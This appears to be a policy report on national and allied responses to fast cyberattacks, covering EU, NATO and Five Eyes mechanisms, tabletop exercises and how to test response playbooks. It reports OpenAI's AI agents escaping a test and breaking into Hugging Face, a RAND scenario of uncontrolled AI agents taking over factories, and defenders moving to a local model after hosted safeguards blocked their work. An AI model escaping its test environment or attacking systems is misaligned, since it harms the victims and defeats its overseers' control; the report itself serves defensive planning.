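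The same models can also help defenders. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the evidence was full of real attack commands. Its staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own computers. It helped them work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, and the analysis sent none of the stolen passwords in the evidence outside the company. OpenAI did not give Hugging Face access to its programme for approved defenders until afterwards.

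Before an attack, governments should get the main AI companies to approve their response teams and provide a phone number that the teams can call, even at night, to get a mistaken block lifted. Each team should also have an open-weight model that it has checked and practised with. A small utility can't afford the hardware to run one, so a regional team or an industry centre would have to run it for them.

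### Depending on a few suppliers

The more responders rely on hosted models, the more power the suppliers have over the response. According to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026), administration officials had to press for federal agencies to get wider access to Anthropic's Mythos model to test their own networks. Anthropic had good reason to be careful with the model, but this meant a private company helped decide which agencies could look for flaws first. Officials may also hesitate to investigate a company whose tools they need at the time, and OpenAI was both the source of the Hugging Face intrusion and a seller of defences against such attacks.

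Governments can reduce the risk by signing contracts early. These could fix the price and the amount of computing reserved for emergencies, and bar a supplier from cutting off responders during a dispute. A second supplier helps only if it doesn't rent its computers from the same cloud company as the first. Response teams should also rehearse an incident in which their usual supplier is the suspect, using another company's model and copies of the evidence that the supplier can't alter.

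## How can allied governments act together in time?

Allied governments can warn one another of an attack within hours, because a national response team can send a warning without waiting for a joint decision. Lending experts usually takes a day or more. Publicly blaming a state or imposing sanctions together can take months or years, since many governments have to agree on the evidence and the response. Allies can save time by sending warnings and technical help without waiting for the meetings needed to agree on sanctions.

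### Five tasks at different speeds

| Task | When it is needed | Whose agreement it needs | An example of the time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Within hours | The country that has the information | About 12 days for a joint advisory on the Log4j software flaw in 2021 |
| Technical help | Within a day | The victim and the helper | The EU aims for 24 hours after a request |
| Joint disruption of attackers | Hours for one server, months for a gang | Usually each country where police seize something | Months for the LockBit ransomware gang, up to February 2024 |
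| Public attribution | When the evidence is good enough | Every government that signs | 75 days after the Viasat attack of 2022 |
| Shared economic measures | Days for supplies, longer for sanctions | For EU sanctions, all 27 governments | Three years from the NotPetya attack to EU sanctions |

Individual agencies published their own warnings within days of the Log4j flaw's disclosure, so that case is less alarming than it looks. The joint warning added agreed advice and more signatures. The EU's delay over NotPetya is also partly excusable, because the EU had no legal basis for cyber sanctions until 2019.

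In the LockBit operation, police from ten countries took down 34 servers, but the gang had a new website within a week. Countries can act faster in urgent cases through the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, whose members, around 80 countries, each keep a contact on duty day and night. Through these contacts, a Polish investigator can ask Japan to save a server's logs before the attacker deletes them. To read the logs, the investigator normally has to make a separate, slower legal request.

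### One attack in its first day

Suppose a software company manages equipment for mobile carriers in Poland, Belgium, Britain and the United States. Attackers break into the company and start disabling the carriers' equipment at 6 a.m. in Warsaw, which is midnight in New York.

| Hours since the start | What happens | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Calls fail in three Polish regions | The carrier phones Poland's national response team |
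| 2 | The team identifies the intruder's account | It sends the technical traces to the other EU teams, and separately to London and Washington |
| 4 | Carriers in Belgium and Britain find the same account | Each carrier cuts the software company's connection |
| 6 | Poland and Belgium both have serious outages | National crisis officials compare the effects through the EU's crisis network; Poland asks for outside experts |
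| 10 | American carriers find traces too | British and American agencies publish a short alert |
| 12 | Poland wants political support | NATO ambassadors meet at Poland's request |
| 24 | The Polish carrier's early warning falls due under EU law | The carrier files it |
| 30 | The EU's target for sending experts expires | A private response firm should be at work |

Most of these times are invented, but the last two rows follow EU rules and targets. The steps that limit the damage most come in the first four hours. None of them needs a vote, but they do need someone in Washington to answer the phone at 2 a.m. Britain and the United States are not members of the EU's networks, so Poland's team also needs phone numbers for both.

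A real attack unfolded similarly in September 2025, when ransomware hit Collins Aerospace, an American company whose check-in software many airports share. The attack began on a Friday, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, confirmed the cause the following Monday, according to Bloomberg's *Ransomware Hack Caused European Airport Delays, Canceled Flights* (2025). Airports responded before the cause was confirmed. Lawfare describes staff writing baggage tags by hand and coordinating gate changes by radio.

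### The EU's blueprint and its response reserve

The EU's non-binding plan, the *Council Recommendation on an EU blueprint for cyber crisis management* (2025), divides the work into three levels. National response teams exchange technical traces. The officials who run each country's crisis response meet in EU-CyCLONe, the European cyber crisis liaison organisation network, where they assess the damage, propose measures and brief ministers. Governments coordinate politically in the Council of the European Union, and the country holding its rotating presidency decides whether to start the EU's general crisis procedure.

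The EU counts an incident as "large-scale" if it exceeds one member country's capacity to respond or has a significant impact on at least two. The incident becomes a "cyber crisis" if it stops the EU's internal market from working properly or seriously endangers the public in several countries. *Cyber Activity Balance 2025*, by EuRepoC, a group that tracks politically important cyberattacks, points to a problem with how these definitions handle the cumulative effects of many small attacks. The American severity scale has the same weakness.

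The response teams and EU-CyCLONe each decide for themselves when to activate. They don't have to wait for ministers, but one network could be on alert while the other is not. ENISA runs the secretariat for both and helps keep a current list of each country's crisis officials. The Council of the European Union also wants plans for crises in which the internet and phones are down. There seems to be no detailed public account of how well EU-CyCLONe has handled a real crisis.

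The Cyber Solidarity Act, an EU law in force since February 2025, created the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a group of private response firms that the EU has hired in advance. Member states, EU institutions and some associated countries can ask for help, and the EU can use leftover services for prevention, according to ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve*. Ukraine joined the scheme in June 2026, after Moldova, according to the European Commission's *EU provides cyber support to Ukraine against major attacks* (2026). That month's Cyber Europe exercise included the Reserve for the first time, according to ENISA's *Cyber Europe 2026* (2026). No government seems to have published an account of using the Reserve in a large real attack.

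The Reserve is small. Its budget is €36 million over three years, according to ENISA's *How will the EU Cybersecurity Reserve be funded?*. If a team of five costs €10,000 a day and each job takes 15 days, the yearly budget buys:

€12 million / (15 × €10,000) = 80 jobs

That is about three for each EU country, before Moldova, Ukraine or the EU's own institutions ask for any. It would help with one bad attack on a few carriers, but not with hundreds of victims in a month. The firms also have other clients. When response companies turned victims away in November 2026, a government without guaranteed access could have been among them. The contracts should therefore reserve staff as well as set a price.

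### NATO and Article 5

NATO's 32 members must all agree before the alliance acts. In 2023 it launched a virtual support service that lets members offer technical help to an ally under attack. The service relies on what members volunteer, and there seems to be no public record of what it has done in a major incident.

Any NATO member that feels threatened can call for consultations under Article 4 of the alliance's treaty. Under Article 5, members agree to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. NATO said in 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger Article 5, and added in 2021 that a series of smaller ones might too. It has never published a threshold, partly so that attackers can't stay just below it.

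Invoking NATO's Article 5 would take several decisions. The victim would ask for help, and the allies would have to agree that the cyberattack did enough damage to count as an armed attack. Each member would then choose its own response, such as sending engineers, imposing sanctions or using force. An attack that killed many people by cutting off heat in winter would be a much stronger case for invoking it than ransomware at a carmaker.

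The NATO allies have invoked Article 5 only once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They agreed within about a day that it would apply if the attack had come from abroad, and confirmed on 2 October that it applied, after the United States presented its evidence. So the allies can agree unanimously and quickly when the damage is obvious, and they can make a promise conditional on later evidence. Albania had a harder case in 2022, when hackers working for Iran disrupted its government services. Its prime minister considered asking the allies to invoke Article 5 but decided against it.

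AI could make such cases more common. In *The End of the Gray Zone?*, Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) argue that cyberattacks have rarely decided conflicts because people could repair the damage faster than attackers could repeat it. They propose comparing the speed of attack with the speed of recovery. If attackers disable ten substations a day and engineers repair five, 50 will be out of service after ten days, even though each can be repaired.

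The arithmetic is right, but no publicly known case fits it yet. Bahrami and colleagues acknowledge that Ukraine recovered quickly from Russia's cyberattacks at the start of the 2022 invasion, and Poland's heating plant was running again before its customers noticed. Two of the writers also work for Dreadnode, a company that builds offensive AI agents. Their measure is still useful to NATO because it depends on damage that allies can count, not on whether a weapon is physical.

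NATO has no hackers of its own to attack enemy networks, so members lend their capabilities and keep control of them. Mulrine Grobe (2025), in *With Russian cyberattacks on the rise, NATO nations ready to play offense*, reported growing interest in striking back. An ally that strikes back alone can draw the others into the consequences, so it should at least tell them first.

### The Five Eyes

The Five Eyes are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which have shared intelligence since the 1940s. Their cybersecurity agencies often publish joint advisories that describe an attacker's methods and explain how to find and remove the attacker. Each agency decides whether to sign, and agencies outside the group can sign too. Thirteen countries backed the August 2025 advisory on Salt Typhoon.

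A small water utility can use an advisory without a security clearance. But the agencies usually publish one only after investigators understand the campaign, and by then attackers may have been active for months. For a fast attack, the agencies should publish a one-page alert first and add the analysis later.

| Body | Members | Decision rule | Resources | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU-CyCLONe | 27 EU countries; the Commission joins for large incidents | The network activates itself; each country runs its own response | Contact list and secretariat | Exercises; little published about real crises |
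| EU Reserve | EU countries and institutions, Moldova, Ukraine | The victim asks | €36 million over three years | June 2026 exercise; no published large deployment |
| NATO | 32 countries | All must agree | Members' experts and armed forces | Article 5 once, never for a cyberattack |
| Five Eyes | 5 countries | Each agency chooses | Large intelligence services | Frequent joint advisories |

### What slows allies down

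Secrecy can hinder information sharing even between allies. An agency may know an attacker's address only because it is spying on the attacker, and sharing the address could reveal that. Intelligence services often write a version of the report that leaves out the source. Writing that version first can save hours, since an engineer in an allied country needs the address but doesn't need to know how the agency got it.

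Laws can also hinder joint action. In September, Muncaster (2026) reported in *EU Auditors Warn Information-Sharing Gaps Are Hindering Cyber Incident* that the EU's auditors had found that national security laws limited what countries shared, and that roles were unclear between the response teams and EU-CyCLONe. Two of the hubs in a planned EU alert system, ATHENA and ENSOC, had not started work because of purchasing delays. The European Commission (2026) has called EU law on cybersecurity a solid framework if governments implement it effectively, but the audit suggests that they have not yet fully done so.

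Britain and the United States number their severity scales in opposite directions, so an official who passes on only the number could mislead an ally about how serious an attack is. EU-CyCLONe is supposed to agree on a common European scale by June 2027. Until then, officials should leave the number out and describe the effects, such as "two million people can't make calls".

The need for unanimity mainly delays the response to the attacker. In September 2026, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen proposed an emergency protocol that any EU country could trigger to bring all 27 governments together. Martin (2026) noted in *EU chief wants joint response to cyberattacks, sabotage* that she had not explained what would happen once they met. That same week, EU ambassadors failed to agree on a routine six-month renewal of sanctions on Russia because France and Slovakia wanted one billionaire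 taken off the list. They extended the sanctions for seven days instead. If the protocol doesn't change the voting rules, governments will meet sooner but won't necessarily reach a decision sooner.

The cuts at CISA also give allies reason to doubt how much the United States can help. In April 2025, American funding for the main public catalogue of software flaws, which defenders worldwide use, came within a day of running out before CISA extended it. ENISA opened a European database the following month, though it had planned to do so before the funding nearly lapsed.

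CSIS recommends that the United States make new agreements with foreign partners to share threat information in real time. A security executive told Muncaster that Europe should learn from CISA's automatic feed of technical traces, but CSIS cites a congressional research report that found mixed participation and value. Allies should use American warnings when they come and make sure that at least one other country can also provide them.

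### Large bodies and small groups

Suppose each government has a 98% chance of agreeing to a measure within a day, and their decisions are independent. The chance that all agree is:

6 governments: 0.98^6 ≈ 89%

27 governments: 0.98^27 ≈ 58%

32 governments: 0.98^32 ≈ 52%

Governments influence one another, so they may all agree at once, as in 2001, or one objection may encourage others. But a small group usually faces fewer possible vetoes, and its members can settle more beforehand.

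Lithuania leads one such group, a handful of EU countries that keep joint cyber response teams. They activated a team for Ukraine on 22 February 2022, two days before the Russian invasion. The Joint Expeditionary Force, a British-led military group of ten northern European countries, can run an operation without all its members taking part. In late 2023 it used one of its prepared response options for the first time, sending ships and aircraft to protect undersea cables and pipelines.

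A small group of allies could agree, for example, that if phone carriers in two member countries report the same intruder within 12 hours, every member will tell its carriers to cut the shared supplier's connection, and each unaffected member will lend one response team. The agreement shouldn't include action against the attacker, because two matching reports don't show who the attacker is.

Small groups leave out countries that attackers can also target. Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine took part in the EU's exercise in June, according to the European Commission (2026), which suggests that planners know warnings should reach beyond the EU. It makes sense for small groups to act first and for large bodies to spread the warning and find more help. Governments should also check that they haven't promised the same experts to several groups.

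### Mutual aid for chip makers and phone companies

North American power companies have long sent repair crews to one another after storms, and now have a voluntary scheme for lending cybersecurity specialists too. Members sign a confidentiality agreement when they join, so it is already in place when someone needs help. Phone companies in allied countries could set up a similar scheme, with further agreements on who pays, who is liable for mistakes and who may enter a control room.

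Allied governments could also share spare equipment. Suppose five countries each have one large carrier, and each carrier has a 10% chance a year of needing replacement core servers, the machines that recognise customers and route their calls. If the failures are unrelated, two shared sets would be enough in about 99% of years. If one attack through a common supplier destroyed the servers of all five, two sets would leave three carriers without replacements. The spares also have to be compatible with each carrier's network. This is easier when all the carriers buy from the same supplier, but that also makes a joint failure more likely.

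Chip shortages are harder to relieve because allies can't lend one another a chip plant. They can share stocks of simple, long-lived chips, send engineers and spare parts for damaged machines, and promise not to block one another's orders. They need to make that promise before a shortage. In March 2020, for example, Germany restricted exports of medical masks, even to other EU countries, until the EU pressed it to relent.

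Fourteen countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, signed a supply chain agreement in 2023 that lets members call an emergency meeting. Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC is based, is not a member. The EU's powers over chip orders mostly apply only within its borders, so an agreement with Taiwan about who gets repair engineers first would probably help European customers more than another EU meeting would.

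### How attribution can make a crisis worse

In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, two teenagers in California and a young Israeli broke into American military computers. Officials at first suspected Iraq. Some attackers also plant false clues. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics contained code that pointed to North Korea, but the United States and Britain later blamed Russia's military.

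A shared tool is a weaker clue than a shared control server, and a rough calculation shows how much weaker. Suppose investigators begin with a 30% suspicion of one state. They find ARTEX, which they think appears in 80% of that state's attacks and 50% of everyone else's. The probability becomes:

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 41%

If they also find a control server that appears in 60% of the state's attacks and 3% of others, and the two clues are independent, the probability rises to about 93%, so roughly one accusation in 15 would be wrong. That is good enough for privately telling allies which traces to look for, but it is weak grounds for disabling another country's servers, especially if an ally with its own quarrel might join in.

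Early public statements about who is behind an attack don't always cause trouble. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, gave no hard evidence when he said that Russian intelligence services might be behind the December 2025 attack on the country's energy system, according to ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid*. Investigators later disagreed about which group was responsible, but this did little diplomatic harm because the main suspects were all Russian.

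Even a correct accusation can provoke another attack. In September 2022 Albania publicly blamed Iran for that summer's cyberattack and broke off diplomatic relations. Within days hackers attacked Albania again, and the FBI and CISA judged this was probably retaliation. Albania may still have been right to speak, since attackers can also draw conclusions from silence. But a government should secure its most important systems before making an accusation, and tell its allies in time for them to do the same.

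### The Paris Call and a line to a rival

AI incidents are another reason to be careful, because the attacker may be a program that nobody ordered to attack. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call sets no deadlines and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Without a deadline, a carrier under attack can't count on receiving an alert the same day. The signatories could make the call more useful by agreeing on a phone number and a time limit for alerts.

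After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a separate channel with China for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Neither government seems to have published who answers it or what counts as an incident.

Allies share technical traces of an attack so that they can find the intruder in their own networks. Sharing those traces with a rival would reveal how a country detects the rival's spies. A message to a rival should instead address whether the attack was deliberate, whether the rival controls it and when it will stop.

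In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI publicly identified the agents as its own ten days after the attack began. If an American company's agents escaped and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese investigators would see an attack from American servers on their electricity supply, and a ten-day wait for an explanation would be dangerous between two nuclear powers. An American official could call within the hour, admit the mistake and say that the agents will stop at noon. If they do, China would have some evidence that the official is telling the truth.

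A government can lie on such a line, use it to gain time for a real attack, or refuse to answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

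## What do exercises show about whether playbooks work?

Exercises show that officials who face an unfamiliar cyberattack spend much of their time debating who did it, how serious it is and who may act. They don't yet show that a playbook would save that time, because nobody seems to have published a comparison of teams with and without one. Most of these exercises are tabletops, in which people hear a scenario in stages and discuss what they would do, without having to disconnect a real machine.

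### Three deadly attacks

*A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri, 2025) describes three games that CSIS ran to see how American leaders might respond to a cyberattack that kills people. Experts from government, industry, universities and think tanks played cabinet-level officials advising the president. At the end, the organisers asked the players whether the country was at war.

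| Suspected attacker | Attack | Deaths | Evidence of who did it | Players who said "at war" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Blackouts in major US cities for days in winter | A few, indirectly | Two security firms disagreed; intelligence agencies undecided | 6 of 10 |
| China | Poisoned drinking water in Chicago, during a blockade of Taiwan | Tens | Low confidence | 9 of 11 |
| Iran | Breach of the Hoover Dam | Thousands | High confidence | 8 of 9 |

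In all three games, players wanted to help people at home and punish the attacker without starting a wider war. In the Russia game they didn't know whom to punish, and one player complained that they had to "hurry up and wait". Players with cyber expertise added that a cyber counterattack would take weeks to prepare. In the Iran game, players called for military strikes straight away.

The China game has the clearest lesson for a playbook. Its players were eager to leave the recovery to domestic agencies, and they mentioned Taiwan 50 times and Chicago 11 times. If the most senior officials are likely to be busy with a foreign crisis, someone else needs the authority to run the recovery without them.

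The votes are much weaker evidence. The Iran game combined the most deaths, the surest attribution and the weakest opponent, so nobody can tell which of these made players favour force. The groups were also tiny. Even if the ten people in the Russia game were a random sample of senior officials, the true share answering yes could be from about 26% to 88%. Harding and colleagues want to run 30 to 40 more games that vary four things: whether people die, how strong the opponent is, how clear the attribution is and how involved cyber experts are. Two versions of each would give 16 combinations, so they could play each one about twice.

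### When nobody controls the attacker

RAND ran a single scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and needed no preparation (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Players again took the roles of the president's main security advisers. In the scenario, an attack on self-driving cars, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. A week later, investigators traced it to AI agents that no one controlled and that were spreading around the world and taking over factories.

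In every run, the players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected. They wanted to move quickly against China in places such as the Taiwan Strait if it had attacked, but they wanted its help to lock down networks if the culprit was a runaway AI, and they could hardly do both.

Players found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible for the attack, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. These are good candidates for pre-authorised actions. But players in all four runs also wanted to shut down the most vulnerable machines, and they didn't know whether the government could do that. The government would need to know where those machines are and be able to reach the companies that run them.

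The players asked for playbooks on five subjects:

- messages to the public
- cooperation with other countries
- selective shutdowns
- continuing AI research during an attack
- rules for fighting an AI

This is weaker support for playbooks than it sounds, because the organisers had set out to learn which playbooks players wanted. Also, only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government staff, and 11 of those 17 were in the fourth run.

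*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France that used the same format, with 15 to 20 senior officials in each. In the scenario, criminals used a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake. In the second half, a rival released an equally capable open-weight model, and pressure on the developer no longer helped.

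The officials had no agreed trigger for declaring a national crisis, so they debated whether they were in one instead of responding. They also had to trust the developer's account of how dangerous its model was. Governments had a similar problem in July 2026, when OpenAI controlled most of the information about its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

### Faster and bolder attackers

On 21 July 2026, members of two House committees played a game about a 2027 crisis over Taiwan against an AI agent representing Beijing. CSIS's *Red Kraken* explains that the agent had been trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, including ports, railways and logistics software, and needed three more tokens than its opponent to win a target.

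The lawmakers spread their defences widely, and Red Kraken repeatedly shifted its attacks to whatever they had left exposed. It first concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days. It then added attacks on the IT companies that connect shippers with the government, and finally tampered with the data that AI software uses to schedule cargo.

This seems to be the closest any published 2026 exercise has come to an AI-speed attack, but it didn't test speed, because the two sides took turns and the agent had to wait while the lawmakers talked. The recovery time of three to five days is also only a result from the game, and a real port might recover faster or slower. CSIS wants Congress to fund more games of this kind and to work with think tanks like itself, so it has a reason to present this one as a success.

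The organisers of another Taiwan simulation reached a similar conclusion, advising Washington to prepare for attacks that disrupt civilian services and pressure Taiwan without starting open war (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent Taiwan simulation highlights US cyberdefense gaps against China, experts warn*).

An exercise by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, an American policy group, featured a hostile state that made no effort to hide its identity and limited itself only by staying below the obvious thresholds for war. Attribution should have been much easier, yet the Center still recommended reviewing how organisations share information and building up the country's capacity to respond. It also called for more consistent security rules and less dependence on a few IT suppliers. If organisations share information slowly even when everybody knows the attacker, better attribution won't solve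 the problem by itself.

### CISA's exercises

CISA has come closest to testing a playbook before publishing it. At its first AI tabletop exercise, a four-hour session in June 2024, more than 50 AI experts discussed an attack on an AI-enabled system, according to SecurityWeek. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise* describes the second, in which AI companies and infrastructure operators worked with a draft of the AI playbook. Such an exercise can reveal confusing instructions and missing contacts, but it can't measure how much time the playbook saves unless another group tries the same scenario without it.

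Cyber Storm, CISA's national exercise, is much larger. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX After-Action Report* (2024) describes a simulated attack through badly configured cloud services, mainly against food and agriculture. State governments, companies and foreign partners took part. The exercise runs every two years, so a tenth was due in 2026, but CISA doesn't seem to have published a report on one.

Practising for a problem doesn't guarantee that anyone fixes it. Two years after Cyber Storm IX, CISA had to respond to a leak of its own credentials and found that it had no playbook for its cloud systems. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office found a similar weakness at the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which lacked a formal way to track lessons and corrections. The Department of Homeland Security has since set up a system for this. According to Legis1's summary of a Congressional Research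 Service report, the results of the national exercises that Congress requires are not public. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the same fault recurs.

### Which findings recur?

| Finding | Where it appeared | How much it depends on the story |
|---|---|---|
| Players tie their response to attribution | All four RAND runs; the Russia game and partly the China game | Little, though the organisers chose how long the uncertainty lasted |
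| Nobody has agreed what counts as a crisis or an act of war | The CSIS games on Russia and China; the three European exercises | Little |
| Officials don't know what they can shut down, or how | All four RAND runs | Somewhat, because the attack hit so many kinds of machine |
| Governments depend on companies for information | The RAND runs and the European exercises | Little |
| Leaders favour military strikes | The Iran game | Heavily |
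| Governments need a way to fight or talk to an AI | The second half of the RAND runs | Entirely |
| Acting against the AI developer is politically costly | The European exercises | Heavily, because the state had funded the company |

The first four findings also match real events, which is a better reason to believe them than the number of games, because the exercises are not independent. Seven of the runs used RAND's format, and Harding worked on both sets of CSIS games.

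In these games, players wait for attribution even when some useful steps don't depend on it. A playbook could list those steps so that nobody has to rediscover them. The games can't show that attribution is slow, because the organisers decided when players would learn who was responsible.

### What a game can't show

Players in these exercises know that their decisions won't hurt anyone. Someone who recommends shutting down a power grid in a two-hour meeting won't have to explain it to a hospital, and nobody has to wake up at 2 a.m. to make the decision. Most of the exercises also give players White House roles and leave out the shift supervisor who would actually disconnect the system, so they can't test whether that person would follow the playbook or call a manager first.

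Organisers also influence the result. A wargame can fail because of weak objectives, rules, participants or analysis, among other things, according to research discussed by the Atlantic Council. The Center's exercise has this kind of problem, because one of its stated aims was "documenting that resilience requires a continuous feedback loop", and an exercise designed to document a claim is unlikely to produce evidence against it.

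A single run can still prove that a plan fails. If the emergency number rings in an empty office, the number of players doesn't matter. Proving that a plan works is much harder. Suppose that a plan would fail in 20% of crises. The chance that it nevertheless succeeds in four runs out of four is:

0.8^4 ≈ 41%

It would take 14 successes in a row to bring that chance below 5%, and the runs would have to resemble real crises.

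Real incidents offer some evidence too. At the federal agency that hackers entered through an unpatched flaw, the untested response plan delayed outside help and restricted access to important systems, according to Digital Watch. But an agency that neglects its plan probably neglects other things, so the case doesn't show how much a tested plan would have helped.

### Britain prepared for the wrong pandemic

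An organisation can practise diligently for an event that never comes. In October 2016, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of an influenza pandemic in Britain. Officials treated influenza as the most likely pandemic, and their plans focused much more on coping with large numbers of sick and dead people than on stopping the spread. When COVID-19 arrived, Britain needed mass testing and contact tracing that it didn't have.

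Britain had also rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak in Exercise Alice, held earlier in 2016, which dealt with Middle East respiratory syndrome and raised questions about quarantine and contact tracing. The main plan stayed focused on influenza. Even for Cygnus, the government had completed only 8 of the 22 lessons by June 2020. The failure therefore came both from planning for the wrong scenario and from leaving much of the work identified by the exercises undone.

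Mengesha and colleagues report that a later official review advised the government to prepare for a wider range of scenarios and to examine how failures in one service affect others. In 2026, Britain assessed all 23 of its national response capabilities and for the first time had a team look for faults in the assessment.

Cyber planners could repeat the mistake if they rehearse only a Chinese attack during a Taiwan crisis, the scenario in several of the American games. A faulty software update or a test that got out of control could shut down the same ports. One exercise in three could start by telling players which services have failed and withhold the cause until the end.

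### Which countries have plans and practise them?

The widest comparison covers AI incidents rather than cyberattacks in general. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assesses 24 countries on 22 indicators, two of which concern emergency plans and exercises. Each indicator is graded from S (highest) to D, and S and A count as "relatively stable arrangements". The three researchers led the assessment for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing.

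| Grade | Emergency response at home | Sharing and exercises with other countries |
|---|---|---|
| S | An emergency plan that covers AI, a response to a real incident, a review afterwards, and either coordination between agencies or a record of recovery | An agreement to share AI risk information, joint warnings or guidance, and a multinational exercise |
| A | A plan; coordination, a review or a record of recovery; and an exercise or a real response | A multinational exercise, plus a sharing agreement or joint warnings |
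| B | A plan, plus coordination, an exercise or a real response | Any one of the three items needed for S |
| C | A plan, an exercise or a real response | Membership of an international emergency response network |
| D | None of these | None of these |

About 40% of the 24 countries earned an S or A for emergency response at home, and fewer than 30% (at most seven) did so for sharing and exercises with other countries. Monitoring scores were higher, with about two-thirds earning an S or A for spotting AI risks. Many governments can apparently notice a problem but have not practised responding to it.

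The grades don't measure whether the plans work. A country can get an S for emergency response without holding an exercise, if it has handled a real incident and reviewed it. General cybersecurity plans don't count unless they mention AI, so a country with an excellent plan for blackouts could score badly. The researchers used public information up to 31 August 2026 and warn that failing to find a document doesn't prove that a country has no plan. They chose the 24 countries partly because information about them was available, so the shares don't apply to the rest of the world.

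### A fair test

A better test would give two sets of teams the same fast attack and let only one set use pre-authorised actions. The break-in at the company that maintains 400 utilities would suit this test. Each team would include a real shift supervisor, a manager and someone playing CISA's duty officer, and would work on a copy of a control system. The attack would continue while they talked, with new victims appearing every few minutes.

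Chance should decide which teams get the playbook page. The others would get the same training time and an ordinary response plan, so that extra practice couldn't explain the difference. Observers would record three things:

- time to decision, from the moment the trigger appears
- time to isolation, when the system is off outside networks and still providing its service
- wrongful shutdowns, including isolation after a false alarm and any isolation that stops the service

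Most alarms in the test should be false, as they are in real control rooms. If half were real, players would soon learn to disconnect every time, and the playbook page would seem more effective than it is. Some rounds should also present an event the page doesn't fit, to see whether people follow it anyway.

The number of teams depends on how much their times vary. A common rule of thumb for the number needed in each group is:

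n ≈ 16 × (s / d)^2

Here s is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely times vary within a group, and d is the difference that the test should detect. If s is 60 minutes and the page saves 45 minutes, each group needs about 29 teams, or 58 in all, which is expensive but possible. If the page saves only 15 minutes, each group needs 256 teams, which is probably not feasible.

Suppose that the page makes isolation 45 minutes faster, but wrongful shutdowns rise from 5 to 20 per 100 false alarms. If the faster isolation saves $10 million in a real attack and each wrongful shutdown costs $1 million, the page adds an average cost of $150,000 per false alarm. It is worth having as long as there are fewer than about 67 false alarms for each real attack:

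$10 million / $150,000 ≈ 67

No exercise can supply that ratio, so utilities would have to estimate it from their own alarm records.

The results would be more useful if different organisers measured the same things. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* (2026) argues for shared exercise criteria for agencies and infrastructure operators. Organisers could publish the times and error counts without naming the utilities, which would protect most of the details an attacker might want.

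RAND could start with a smaller test. It is considering future exercises in which players receive ready-made playbooks and criticise them. Withholding the playbook from half the groups and timing every group's decisions would give a first, rough comparison, although the exercises still wouldn't include the people who would have to disconnect systems.
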